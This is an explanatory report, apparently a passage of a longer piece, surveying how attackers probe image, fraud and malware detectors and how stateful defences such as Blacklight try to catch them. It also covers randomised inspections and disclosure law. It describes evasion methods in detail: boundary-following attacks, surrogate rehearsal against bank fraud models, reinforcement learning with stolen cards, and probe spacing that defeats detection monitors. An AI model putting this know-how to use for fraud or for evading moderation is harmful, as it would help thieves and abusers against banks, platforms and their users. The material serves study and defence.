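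Much of the evidence for ARMOR comes from its own model. On one Friday, for example, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR scored 1.37, while six teams assigned with equal probabilities scored −1.47. These scores depend on experts' estimates of the stakes, so they support weighting the targets only if those estimates are roughly right. Taylor and colleagues also report laboratory experiments in which volunteers played the attackers, for money, in a game about pirates and treasure. ARMOR's schedules outperformed equal probabilities in every condition tested.

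The results at the airport itself are harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops. But there was no comparison group, and police were running more checkpoints than before because their budget had grown. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody can count the attacks a schedule deterred, and that switching it off on some days as a test would be impractical at best and possibly unethical.

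A trial in India provides the missing comparison between fixed and rotating checks, though for drunk drivers rather than terrorists. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019) had police stations in Rajasthan either keep their checkpoints at the best location or rotate them among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. According to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were and took other roads. Checking more often made the rotating checkpoints more effective but did not help the fixed ones.

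More frequent checks can also be less effective. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, studied Chile's ban on selling hake, a type of fish, each September. They varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited markets, and sent undercover shoppers to try to buy hake. Predictable inspections worked less well, as expected, but so did frequent ones, because vendors learned from each visit how inspectors worked. Some vendors hid the hake in coolers. Others put it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban, which made inspectors much less likely to fine them.

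Inspections made vendors 17.8 percentage points less likely to display fresh hake. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the drop was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. The result may differ from India's because a fish vendor can learn to pass an inspection, while a drunk driver has few ways to pass a breath test. For screeners, this suggests that every check a sender notices reveals information, even if the sender wasn't probing. It also suggests that unpredictable timing protects a check only if the check is hard to fool.

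### When secrecy helps and when it hurts

Whether to announce checks depends partly on how many there are. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers to work out when a school should tell students exactly what a test will cover. Suppose there are 100 stretches of road and 10 patrols, and speeding on one stretch is worth $20 to a driver. If the fine is $300 and the patrols are hidden, the expected fine is $30, so nobody speeds anywhere. Announcing their positions would free drivers to speed on the other 90 stretches. If the fine is only $100, the expected fine is $10 and hidden patrols deter nobody. Announcing them at least protects 10 stretches. (The numbers are invented.)

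Police with too few patrols can also concentrate them in certain periods. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) showed that intermittent crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. With the $100 fine, police who saved up their patrols and sent out 25 on two days in every five would deter everyone on those days, if drivers knew a crackdown was under way. Similarly, a bank that can review only a few payments might do better to check every transfer of the most damaging kind, and announce that it does, than to spread its reviews too thinly to deter anyone.

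Secrecy can also harm the screener by confusing honest people. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) studied lenders who expect applicants to raise their scores artificially, for instance by holding several credit cards, and who set a higher cutoff to compensate. Suppose people with a true score of 600 or more repay their loans, and anyone can add up to 50 points before it stops being worth the effort. The lender sets the cutoff at 650. If applicants know this, everyone with a true score of 600 or more gets a loan and no one below 600 does.

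Suppose the lender keeps the bar of 650 secret and applicants guess 645 from what happened to their friends. Those with true scores between 600 and 644 raise their scores to 645, and the lender rejects them all. The five-point mistake shuts out nearly everyone who was meant to clear the higher bar with some effort. If applicants guess 655 instead, the harm is much smaller, because only those with true scores from 600 to 604 decide that applying isn't worth the trouble.

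Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in the lender's error rate the price of opacity. They estimated it by simulating how applicants would respond, using 20,222 records from the loan platform Prosper. The error rate rose by about 9 percentage points when each applicant had seen only a few past decisions, and by about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. People with few contacts on the platform to learn from were at a particular disadvantage. In some of the researchers' examples, though, secrecy made the lender more accurate.

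These findings probably matter more for loans, seller accounts and content moderation than for stolen cards. Honest sellers and people who post online adjust to what they think the rules are, but honest cardholders rarely think about the fraud model, so hiding it from them reduces the bank's accuracy only slightly.

The legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that people can game a disclosed system in fewer situations than companies and governments tend to assume. To game a rule, someone has to be able to change the feature it measures without also changing what that feature stands for, and the benefit has to outweigh the effort and expense. A fraudster who learns that a bank trusts ten-year-old accounts still can't open a new account that qualifies, although the disclosure may make stolen old accounts more valuable. Disclosure also lets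 people who were wrongly refused contest the decision.

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, stress that disclosure is only one move in a longer contest. People change their behaviour, the system's owner changes the rule in response, and the result can improve or reduce accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A bank that has to abandon a simple rule because everyone games it might replace it with one that needs more personal data. Secrecy delays this cycle, which helps most when probes are slow or expensive and the rule changes often, and least when the rule is fixed and anyone can test it for free.

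A company can also disclose part of a rule. It can tell a customer that a payment failed because of an unusual location without revealing the score or the threshold.

### What the law requires

The statement of reasons required by Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act must give the facts the platform relied on, the law or contract term it applied, how the user can challenge the decision, and whether the platform used automated means to find the content or make the decision. The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible, but the Act does not require the platform to reveal scores, thresholds or feature weights. These duties apply whether the text comes from a person, a template or an AI agent.

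The Act's exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content may not cover probing. A scammer who tests a few differently worded posts from a new account isn't yet posting in high volume, so the platform may owe the scammer a reason for each removal.

In the EU, people can also demand explanations of some automated decisions under data protection law. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

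Money-laundering law, by contrast, requires secrecy. US law forbids a bank and its staff to tell anyone involved in a transaction that they have reported it as suspicious. EU countries have similar bans under a 2015 directive, and these also stop a bank from revealing that it is analysing a customer for possible money laundering. A regulation adopted in 2024 keeps the ban and will apply directly across the EU from July 2027.

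If a bank explains every ordinary refusal and goes quiet only when it has filed a report, customers can infer the report from its silence, which defeats the purpose of these bans. To keep reports secret, the bank has to give the same uninformative answer to many customers it has never reported.

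## Laboratory attacks on image, fraud and malware detectors

A sender whose item is refused without explanation still learns that it did not go through. Researchers have tested how far an attacker can get with only that information, mostly on image classifiers, because anyone can alter a picture in very small steps. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, the original attack of this kind needed over 100,000 probes to disguise pictures reliably. Later attacks needed a tenth to a thousandth as many.

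### Following the boundary with pass or fail

The attacker starts with two pictures, one that the screener blocks and one that it passes, such as an explicit photo and a holiday snapshot. Blending them in different proportions gives a series of pictures between the two, and binary search finds the point in the series where the verdict changes. The picture there just passes, but it is usually a muddle of both and useless to someone who wants to post the explicit photo.

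The attacker then looks for a point on the boundary that is closer to the original. Suppose the muddled picture is 40 units from the explicit photo, on some measure of how much the pixels have changed. The attacker tilts the direction of the change slightly and submits a picture 40 units away in the new direction. If the screener stops it, the boundary is farther in that direction, and the attacker tries another tilt. If it passes, the boundary is nearer, and the attacker might use a binary search to find it at 37 units. The attacker repeats the process from there until the change is small enough.

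Attacks differ mainly in how they choose the direction in which to change an image. Boundary Attack, the original method, tries random directions. RayS raises or lowers every pixel value by the same amount, then reverses the change in one rectangular block at a time. HopSkipJump submits many slight variations of an image at the detector's decision boundary and uses which ones pass and which are stopped to estimate the next direction. OPT also tries many directions but measures the full distance to the boundary in each, which is more precise but takes more probes.

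Debenedetti and colleagues counted how many of these probes a screener would flag. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and treated a picture as flagged whenever the classifier still recognised what was in it. The table gives the median number of probes each attack took to shrink the change to the picture to a set size.

| Attack | How it measures the change | Probes | Flagged |
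|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Overall change | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary Attack | Overall change | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Overall change | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Overall change | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | Largest change to any pixel | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | Largest change to any pixel | 328 | 244 (74%) |

An attack that works right at the boundary should have a share near 50%, because a small random step is about as likely to land on one side as the other. Boundary Attack and RayS do worse because most tilts bring no improvement, and the screener flags the probe each time one fails.

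### Attacks that draw fewer flags

The simplest way to avoid flags is to replace binary search with the climb from the passing side described earlier, in which the screener flags only the last probe. RayS can sometimes avoid even that flag because it doesn't need the exact distance. It can move on to the next tilt once the climb has shown that the new distance is at least 10% shorter than the old one.

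With these changes, RayS needed between 103 and 181 flagged probes in three tests, less than half as many as before, but two to three and a half times as many unflagged probes. The tests used ordinary ImageNet classes, a classifier that separated dogs from everything else, and a detector of explicit images. In the ImageNet test, a version that climbed in two stages needed 44% fewer flagged probes and 8% fewer unflagged ones than the original.

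Debenedetti and colleagues had less success with attacks that try to keep the overall change small. HopSkipJump spends 93% of its probes on single checks around the boundary point. Each check gives one yes-or-no answer, and the screener flags about half of them, so climbing cannot reduce the number flagged. They replaced the checks with full distance measurements, as in OPT, and made each measurement by climbing. This reduced the number of flagged probes by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but on ImageNet the attack needed about 1,400 times as many unflagged probes. They concluded that such attacks were probably impractical against a real platform.

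In 2025, Salmani and colleagues found a way to have fewer test pictures stopped by the screener. They shift the whole cluster of pictures slightly further into the passing side, and the few that are still stopped count for more in estimating which direction to move next. They combined this with their uneven version of binary search and tried both on 500 ImageNet pictures with several attacks and classifiers.

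The gains were small when a flagged probe counted as two or five unflagged ones. When it counted as 100 or 1,000, the new way of checking alone made the final change to the picture about 40% smaller for the same weighted total of probes. In one test, each attack had a limit of 250,000 and each flag counted as 1,000, which allowed at most 250 flags. Using both improvements cut HopSkipJump's median final change from 23.7 units to 12.3. The new attacks also beat the quiet version of HopSkipJump when the researchers counted only flagged probes.

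These results come from standard research models. The method also assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around the attacker's current point, and Salmani and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for every model.

### A commercial detector and the price of an account

Debenedetti and colleagues also attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The detector rated each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted 4 or 5 as a flag. It was much harder to evade than the research models. They thought this was because it accepted only ordinary image files, in which each pixel has one of 256 brightness levels, so the attack could not take the fine steps it normally relies on. The successful changes typically moved pixels by up to 32 levels. The changes were noticeable, but the pictures were still plainly explicit.

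Ordinary RayS needed 225 probes, of which the detector flagged 172, while the quiet version needed 311, of which the detector flagged 79. The researchers assumed that an attacker on a social network would use up one account for every seven flags, so the ordinary attack would require about 25 accounts and the quiet one about 12.

The numbers of accounts were not measured, unlike the numbers of probes and flags. The company that sells the detector expects customers to send it explicit pictures, so nobody lost access for doing so. The figure of seven came from Facebook's published penalties.

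Meta's current rules do not quite support the conversion. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in November 2024, most violations on Facebook lead to these penalties:

| Strikes | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning |
| 2 to 6 | Temporary loss of some features, such as posting in groups |
| 7 | No posting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting for 30 days |

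A seventh strike therefore blocks the attacker from posting for a day but does not close the account. An attacker who used one account for all 79 flags would be unable to post for almost six years, so opening new accounts would still make sense.

Meta would probably close the account long before then. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, updated in July 2025, it may remove an account after five strikes, depending on how serious and frequent the violations are, or after a single violation in the worst cases. If every account lasted five flags, the quiet attack would need 16 accounts and the ordinary attack would need 35. Meta also disables accounts created to get around its restrictions, so an attacker might lose several at once if Meta could link them.

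Other rules help the attacker. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company may treat several removals at once as a single strike, and strikes expire after a year. So the true number of accounts could be higher or lower than the estimate. The ratio between the two attacks, a little over two to one, is more reliable than either number.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has found the company's rules on bans hard to follow. Bell (2026) reported in June, in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, that the board had "due process concerns" about the rules. In December the board announced a new case on the subject in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026).

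### Why payments are harder to probe than pictures

Someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel, and the pixels are an image classifier's only input. A fraud model checking a payment mostly uses the account's history. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) tested models that used about 30 features for each bank transfer, including the number of transfers in the past day, the total sent in the past month and the usual amount sent from the same internet address. A thief could freely choose only the amount and the time.

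An image attack applied directly to such features can produce a combination of values that no real payment could have, such as three payments today that total €600 and average €150. Even when the combination is possible, the thief may be unable to produce it, because raising the amount of one payment also raises the day's total, the month's total and the average.

Probing also changes what the thief is trying to measure. A fixed classifier treats a picture the same way however often someone submits it. But a €50 payment that goes through adds to the account's count and total, so a second €50 payment is a different input. The thief can switch to another card, but that card has its own history. The thief can therefore hardly take repeated measurements from a fixed starting point, as the image attacks require.

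Carminati and colleagues also considered an insider who could write the features directly into the bank's system. With that access, two of the three image methods fooled their target model 98% to 99% of the time, but only 16% of the results also fooled a different model. The third method fooled its target 12% of the time and a different model 9% of the time. So even an attacker who could set the features directly would need to know a good deal about the model.

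### Rehearsing on a surrogate model

Carminati and colleagues designed an attack that tests transfers on a surrogate model instead of probing the bank. The thief first trains the surrogate on an old set of bank transactions, then uses malware on the victim's device or a stolen password to get a month of the victim's payment history. Next, the thief makes up possible transfers, works out what features each would have and runs them through the surrogate. The thief drops any transfer the surrogate classifies as fraudulent and submits the rest to the bank as real thefts.

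The researchers had two sets of records from the same banking group. The first covered about 549,000 transfers by 53,000 customers in 2012 and 2013, and the second covered about 471,000 transfers by 58,000 customers in 2014 and 2015. The records contained no known frauds, so they added artificial ones based on schemes that bank experts described. They trained six fraud detectors on the later records. In the basic version of the attack, the thief knew nothing about the detector and trained the surrogate on the earlier records.

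They simulated three plans: 20 transfers of €2,500 from each victim, 10 of €10,000, or 5 of €15,000. The surrogate rejected between 30% and 50% of the planned transfers. The bank could inspect the 1% of transactions that its detector rated most suspicious. The ranges below cover the three plans.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Rehearsed frauds missed | Victims for whom the bank caught at least one fraud |
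|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Logistic regression (a linear model) | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Random forest combined with an anomaly detector | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Banksealer (in use at the bank) | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

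Rehearsal worked against the first three detectors. The random forest missed 4% of ordinary frauds but about 60% of rehearsed ones. The Banksealer result is much weaker evidence, because Banksealer missed nearly 90% of frauds even without rehearsal. The researchers had kept the bank's own settings, which mostly treated foreign transactions as suspicious.

The last column matters more to a thief than the middle one. If transfers with a 62% chance of passing were independent, four in a row would all pass only 15% of the time. When the bank used the random forest, it noticed something in 93% of the attacks that used many small transfers and 68% of those that used a few large ones. Carminati and colleagues considered this too risky for a real criminal. Still, attacks using a few large transfers would have taken €8.1 million from 320 victims, compared with €16.2 million if the bank had used logistic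 regression.

Partial knowledge of the bank's system hardly helped. A thief who knew exactly how the bank calculated its features got 85% to 93% of the frauds past the neural network, compared with 85% to 89% for one who didn't. A thief with a complete copy of the detector could get every submitted fraud through, but had to drop many of the planned transfers. Against the random forest, the thief could submit only 31% to 39% of them.

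In practice, the hardest part for an attacker would be getting the data, because banks guard their transaction records. The researchers could not test whether records from one bank would help an attacker evade another bank's detector. They also did not test a detector that the bank kept retraining.

### Learning from stolen cards

A card thief usually has neither a set of bank records nor malware on the victim's phone. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) asked what such a thief could learn from the cards alone. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn rewards.

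For each stolen card, the program uses whatever the thief knows about the card to choose the details of a payment, such as the amount. The reward is 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if it doesn't, and the program adjusts its choices before the next payment. It makes no separate test payments, so every probe is an attempted fraud. Early failures therefore cost the thief money, and the program has to balance trying new patterns against repeating ones that work.

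The researchers used three kinds of data: simulated card payments, about 250,000 real payments made by European cardholders in September 2013, and artificial data unrelated to payments. They attacked a random forest and a neural network, each combined with a rule that rejected extreme values. The table shows what share of all attempts so far had succeeded.

| Data and what the thief controls | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
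|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments, every feature | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Simulated payments, every feature | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulated payments, histories of card and terminal hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated payments, histories of card and terminal hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real payments, a quarter of the features | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% |
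| Real payments, a quarter of the features | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% |

The rows with hidden histories are closest to a real thief's position. Against the random forest, the program barely improved over 4,000 attempts, and a simpler attack that imitated genuine payments did about as well, at 26%. Against the neural network, the program succeeded in 80% of its first 300 attempts and 97% overall, while imitation succeeded in 33%. The two detectors had been almost equally good at catching ordinary frauds, so a bank cannot use a model's accuracy on past fraud to judge how well it will withstand probing. Carminati and colleagues also found the random forest harder to evade than the neural network.

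In the paper's model, each failure uses up one card, so the program in the first row loses 255 cards in its first 300 attempts and makes 45 successful payments. About 88% of its last 3,000 attempts succeed, but few thieves could get enough cards to reach that point. Against the neural network with hidden histories, the whole run of 4,000 attempts would use up about 120 cards.

The experiment's results are hard to apply to a bank. The publisher of the real payment data had disguised its features mathematically, so the researchers had to pick at random which ones the thief could control. They also trained the detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. On the simulated data, the random forest's reported accuracy implies that it would stop about 4% of genuine payments, and the rule against extreme values would stop more. A bank could not turn away that many honest customers,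 so a real detector would have to be more lenient, which could make the thief's task easier.

However, the detectors never changed, and nothing limited how quickly the thief could make payments. Lunghi and colleagues say someone would have to adapt the attack considerably before it could threaten a real system.

### Malware that must still run

An attacker can change one pixel of a photo without visibly altering it, but changing one byte of a program can stop it from working. Lunghi and colleagues describe how earlier attacks on malware detectors avoided this problem by using only changes that keep the file working. These attacks start with an existing malicious file and use reinforcement learning to find which of the changes get it past the detector.

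An attacker can approach an image detector's boundary by blending an explicit photo with a harmless one, but this method does not transfer directly to malware because a blend of a virus and a harmless program would not run. The attacker has to search through combinations of separate changes instead, and each candidate has to pass the detector and still do its job. The attacker can run candidates on a private computer to check that they work, without sending the detector anything.

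In return, a successful file is worth far more than a successful payment because, as Lunghi and colleagues point out, a malware author can use the same file against any number of devices that run the same detector. If 1,000 probes produced a file that infected 10,000 computers (invented figures), the attacker would have needed one probe for every ten infections. By contrast, the card thief in the first row of the table above starts out losing almost six cards for each successful payment.

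Flags have no consequences in private testing, so a malware author would have no reason to use an attack designed to trigger fewer of them. Against a commercial image detector, that kind of attack took 311 probes, compared with 225 for the ordinary kind.

### From a perfect score to a live system

Researchers at Sony tried the same kind of attack in the laboratory and on a working system. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) began with a public set of 1,000 loan applications and a model that picked out the risky ones. Three standard image attacks failed completely at first because the attack software stopped as soon as an application's risk score fell below 0.5, while the model rejected anything above 0.192. Once the researchers gave the software the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time.

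Many of these successes were useless, because the altered applications contained impossible entries, such as a value other than yes or no in a yes-or-no field. For HopSkipJump, 87% of the values were unrealistic. The researchers then restricted the attacks to valid entries and to fields that an applicant could change, and the success rate stayed at 100%. One attack succeeded by changing only the reported status of the applicant's current account.

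For the live test, the researchers used a surrogate model to prepare 44 altered fraudulent transactions and submitted them to an unnamed company's production system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but accepted only six of the 44 (13.6%). With so few attempts, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%.

The live system handled a different task from the loan model, so the 100% and 13.6% figures are not directly comparable. The live test also measured how well a rehearsed attack carries over to another system rather than how well probing works, since the researchers did not report using the system's answers to improve the next attempt. An attacker who used them this way might have done better, but an ordinary fraudster would have had less information, because Cartella and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the training data.

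The other experiments also favored the attacker. No one lost a real account or card, the detector's answers came immediately and directly, and the detectors did not change during the experiments. At 20 payments a day, the 4,000 attempts in the card experiment would take 200 days, long enough for a bank to retrain its model many times.

The image experiments made the task harder than it often is in one respect, though, because an attack counted as successful only if the altered picture stayed close to the original. Lunghi and colleagues note that investigators look at only a small share of payments, so a card thief only has to get a payment past the software, however strange it would look to a person.

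## Laboratory tests of defences against repeated probing

The image detectors in these experiments judged each picture on its own, so an attacker could send a thousand slightly different copies of one photo and get an answer for each. A stateful defence records earlier inputs and looks for series like this, which suggest that someone is probing the detector. It can do this without working out whether any one picture is bad.

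Most designs follow the same steps:

1. The screener reduces each incoming item to a fingerprint, a short code that comes out much the same for similar items.
2. It compares the fingerprint with a store of earlier ones.
3. If the similarity passes a set limit, the screener rejects the item or bans the account. Otherwise it classifies the item as usual.
4. It adds the new fingerprint to the store, and deletes old ones from time to time.

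### Making the attacker pay in accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a separate store of fingerprints for each account. Each fingerprint is a list of 256 numbers from a neural network trained to give similar results for a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies. For each new picture, the screener finds the 50 closest fingerprints in the account's store and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is too small, the screener bans the account. The researchers set the limit so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would trigger it.

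In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, an attacker using Boundary Attack needed 14,720 probes and lost 288 accounts to disguise one picture. NES, which estimates the best direction of change from many nearby pictures, took 325,200 probes and 6,377 accounts. Both attacks lost about one account for every 51 probes, so the screener banned each account almost as soon as it had 50 earlier pictures to compare.

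An attacker who knows about the defence can alter each picture before sending it, hoping to change the fingerprint but not the classifier's answer. When the alteration was a change in brightness, the attack still needed 264 accounts and succeeded only 55% of the time. Using a neural network trained to produce the alterations raised the success rate to 76% and reduced the number of accounts to 97. The same attack needed only 12 accounts against a simpler defence that compared raw pixels, so most of the protection came from the fingerprint.

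An attacker can also learn from the timing of a ban which pictures the screener treats as similar. Chen and colleagues suggested delaying bans until the account reaches one of a few preset numbers of probes. In one version, this gives the attacker up to 10% more probes before a ban, which would reduce the number of accounts needed for the best attack from 97 to about 88.

An honest user who triggers a false alarm loses their account. On a platform that receives a million pictures a day, a rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms daily, and Chen and colleagues conceded that a real service might need a lower rate.

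### One store for every account

Storing each account's past queries separately works only if new accounts are hard to get. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can always get more, so their defence compares each picture with every picture sent from any account since the last daily reset. It rejects pictures that match but does not ban the accounts that sent them.

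Blacklight first rounds the brightness values, which removes very small changes. It then cuts the picture into overlapping strips of 20 values, about 3,000 of them in a small picture, and turns each strip into a number with a one-way function that includes a secret value. The 50 highest numbers form the fingerprint. Changing one value affects at most 20 strips, so most of the 50 numbers stay the same. The attacker cannot work out which strips they came from. If more than 25 of the 50 match those of an earlier picture, Blacklight rejects the new one.

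Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image datasets. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven probes, though Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. When Blacklight rejected every probe it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 probes. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images triggered a match. The 2019 design detected less than 2% of the probes in the same attacks on CIFAR-10, partly because it clears its stored queries after each alarm. Attackers who continued from new accounts beat it 78% to 100% of the time.

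An honest user loses less from a rejected picture than from a closed account, but a shared store can also match uploads from two honest people. If someone uploaded a popular picture that another user had already posted that day, the fingerprints would be identical, and the system would count them as a match unless the platform made an exception for exact copies.

### Attacks that space out their probes

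Every rejection also reveals something about how the defence measures similarity. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, built an attack that uses this information. It first uses binary search to find the smallest change between probes that usually keeps the defence from recognising them as similar. It then keeps its probes about that far apart and replaces any that the screener still rejects. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence is in use.

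They added this method to six existing attacks and tried each on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures protected by Blacklight. NES and Square use the classifier's scores, while the other four use only its final answer. The last column shows how many accounts the original attacks needed against the 2019 design, including one to test how the defence worked.

| Attack | Success against Blacklight, original | Success against Blacklight, adapted | Average probes when successful | Accounts needed against the 2019 design |
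|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 99% | 1,540 | 18 |
| Square | 0% | 93% | 218 | 2 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 82% | 1,615 | 21 |
| QEBA | 0% | 98% | 1,294 | 19 |
| SurFree | 0% | 81% | 145 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 98% | 3,302 | 14 |

The adapted attacks succeeded 38% to 100% of the time on the larger ImageNet photographs. They involved far fewer accounts than the 2019 attacks, partly because newer attacks need fewer probes. Some attackers also had an easier task because they could see scores or would accept any wrong answer instead of a particular one.

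Blacklight slowed the attacks only slightly. NES needs about 900 probes against an undefended classifier and 1,540 against Blacklight. Commercial services charge $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 probes, so the extra probes cost less than a dollar. The largest increase Feng and colleagues found was about $18.

A stricter limit raised Blacklight's false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, or from 2,000 to 9,000 in every million legitimate pictures, and each attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight ran together with a second defence, PIHA, the attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

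In these tests, a rejected probe cost only the usual fee. A platform that also closed accounts after several rejections would make the first stage of the attack much more expensive, because the attacker has to trigger rejections to find the limit. It would also close the accounts of some honest people who send near-duplicates.

Feng and colleagues obtained similar results outside photography, though with less testing. One attack replaces words in film reviews with synonyms, and Blacklight cut its success rate from 100% to zero. An adapted version succeeded 78% of the time but changed a fifth of the words on average, which might ruin a scam message. Against a stateful defence for malware detection, adapted attacks succeeded 30% to 100% of the time. However, they altered the file's bytes much as they would alter pixels, and a malware author has to keep the program working.

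### What the proof about false alarms shows

A defender can't avoid this problem just by choosing a better limit. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues proved in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) that lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the highest detection rate this kind of defence can guarantee.

Their simplest model sorts inputs into boxes, and the defence flags any input that lands in the same box as an earlier one. Honest inputs normally have a box each, and a false alarm happens when one strays into another's box. An attacker starts from an honest input and makes random changes to it. The proof gives this limit:

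detection rate ≤ 1 − m × (1 − f)

Here f is the false alarm rate, and m is the chance that a change is large enough to leave the box when the attacker starts from its centre. If m is 32% and f is 0.1%, the defence can detect at most 68% of the probes. Allowing ten times as many false alarms raises this maximum by only about 0.3 percentage points. If the attacker doubles the typical size of the changes, m rises to 62% for a single feature, and the maximum detection rate falls to 38%.

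At the low false alarm rates a bank or platform could accept, the attacker's spacing matters far more in this model than the defender's tolerance for false alarms. Hooda and colleagues proved a similar limit for more general fingerprints and found the same pattern when they tested Blacklight and PIHA on large image collections.

Spacing probes farther apart also hinders the attacker, because it gives a worse estimate of which direction to move in, so each step achieves less. The number of extra probes in Feng and colleagues' tests suggests that attackers working with pictures can usually tolerate this.

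### Judging the whole series

Two later designs track how a series of probes develops, as well as how similar any two of them are. The first, *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. Pictures from honest users form small, scattered groups. An attack produces a chain of clusters, because the attacker tries many variations on one picture, then moves a step to another picture and tries variations on that.

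The defence adds up the similarities in each linked group and picks out groups with unusually high totals. A neural network then checks whether the shape of the group looks like an attack. An attacker who spaces the probes out weakens each link but still leaves a large group.

Adapted attacks succeeded 4% of the time against this defence, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. Its false alarm rate averaged 0.04%. The defence needed about 20 probes to detect an attack, whereas the older ones needed about five. That delay hardly matters if an attack takes thousands of probes, but some pictures take far fewer to disguise. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a version of Square that also rotated and shifted the pictures beat Blacklight on a third of the CIFAR-10 pictures, after about two probes on average.

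Li, Zhang and colleagues trained the neural network on examples of the same attack methods they tested it against. The adapted attackers also tried only to avoid looking similar and did not try to disguise the shape of the whole series. An attacker who knew about the chains might do better than 4%.

Lee, Fang and Chang's *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) dealt with honest people who send similar pictures, such as nearly identical stills from a security camera. Their design first collects similar pictures, with some random rounding to make the limit harder for attackers to learn. Once it has at least 15, it examines the scores the classifier gave them. An attacker chooses each probe based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a pattern over time, while the scores of camera stills vary without one.

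The researchers tested 100 series each of attack probes, unrelated pictures, camera stills, and copies of one picture with random noise added. Each series contained 50 pictures.

| Series flagged, out of 100 | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | New design, both collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unrelated pictures | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Camera stills | 100 | 96 | 0 |
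| Noisy copies | 97 | 76 | 0 |

In a stream of 7,000 innocent pictures mixed with attack probes, the new design still found 98% to 100% of the probes, depending on the attack. Its average false alarm rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, compared with 31% and 42% for Blacklight. The paper defines this rate as the share of flagged pictures that were innocent, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1% that Blacklight's developers reported. Retuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but cut its detection rate to between 54% and 67%.

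The evidence that the new design withstands adapted attacks is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried two such attacks on 20 pictures from each collection, and neither succeeded within 50,000 probes. But the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so the attacks may have been less effective in the new test. Even if they were not, no successes in 20 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

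Honest repetition would probably be a bigger problem for payments than for pictures, because customers pay the same rent every month and buy the same coffee every morning. A defence that reacted to a thief raising the amount in small steps could easily react to these customers too. None of these studies tested this on payments.

### Slow probing and offline rehearsal

A patient attacker can wait until the system deletes its stored fingerprints. If the 2019 design kept fingerprints for 100 hours, an attacker who waited that long before each of the 97 expected bans would need about 13 months to disguise one picture. Waiting out Blacklight's daily resets would take about three years with the fastest of the five attacks that its developers tried. Attackers who space their probes as Feng and colleagues did have much less need to wait, and neither estimate covers them.

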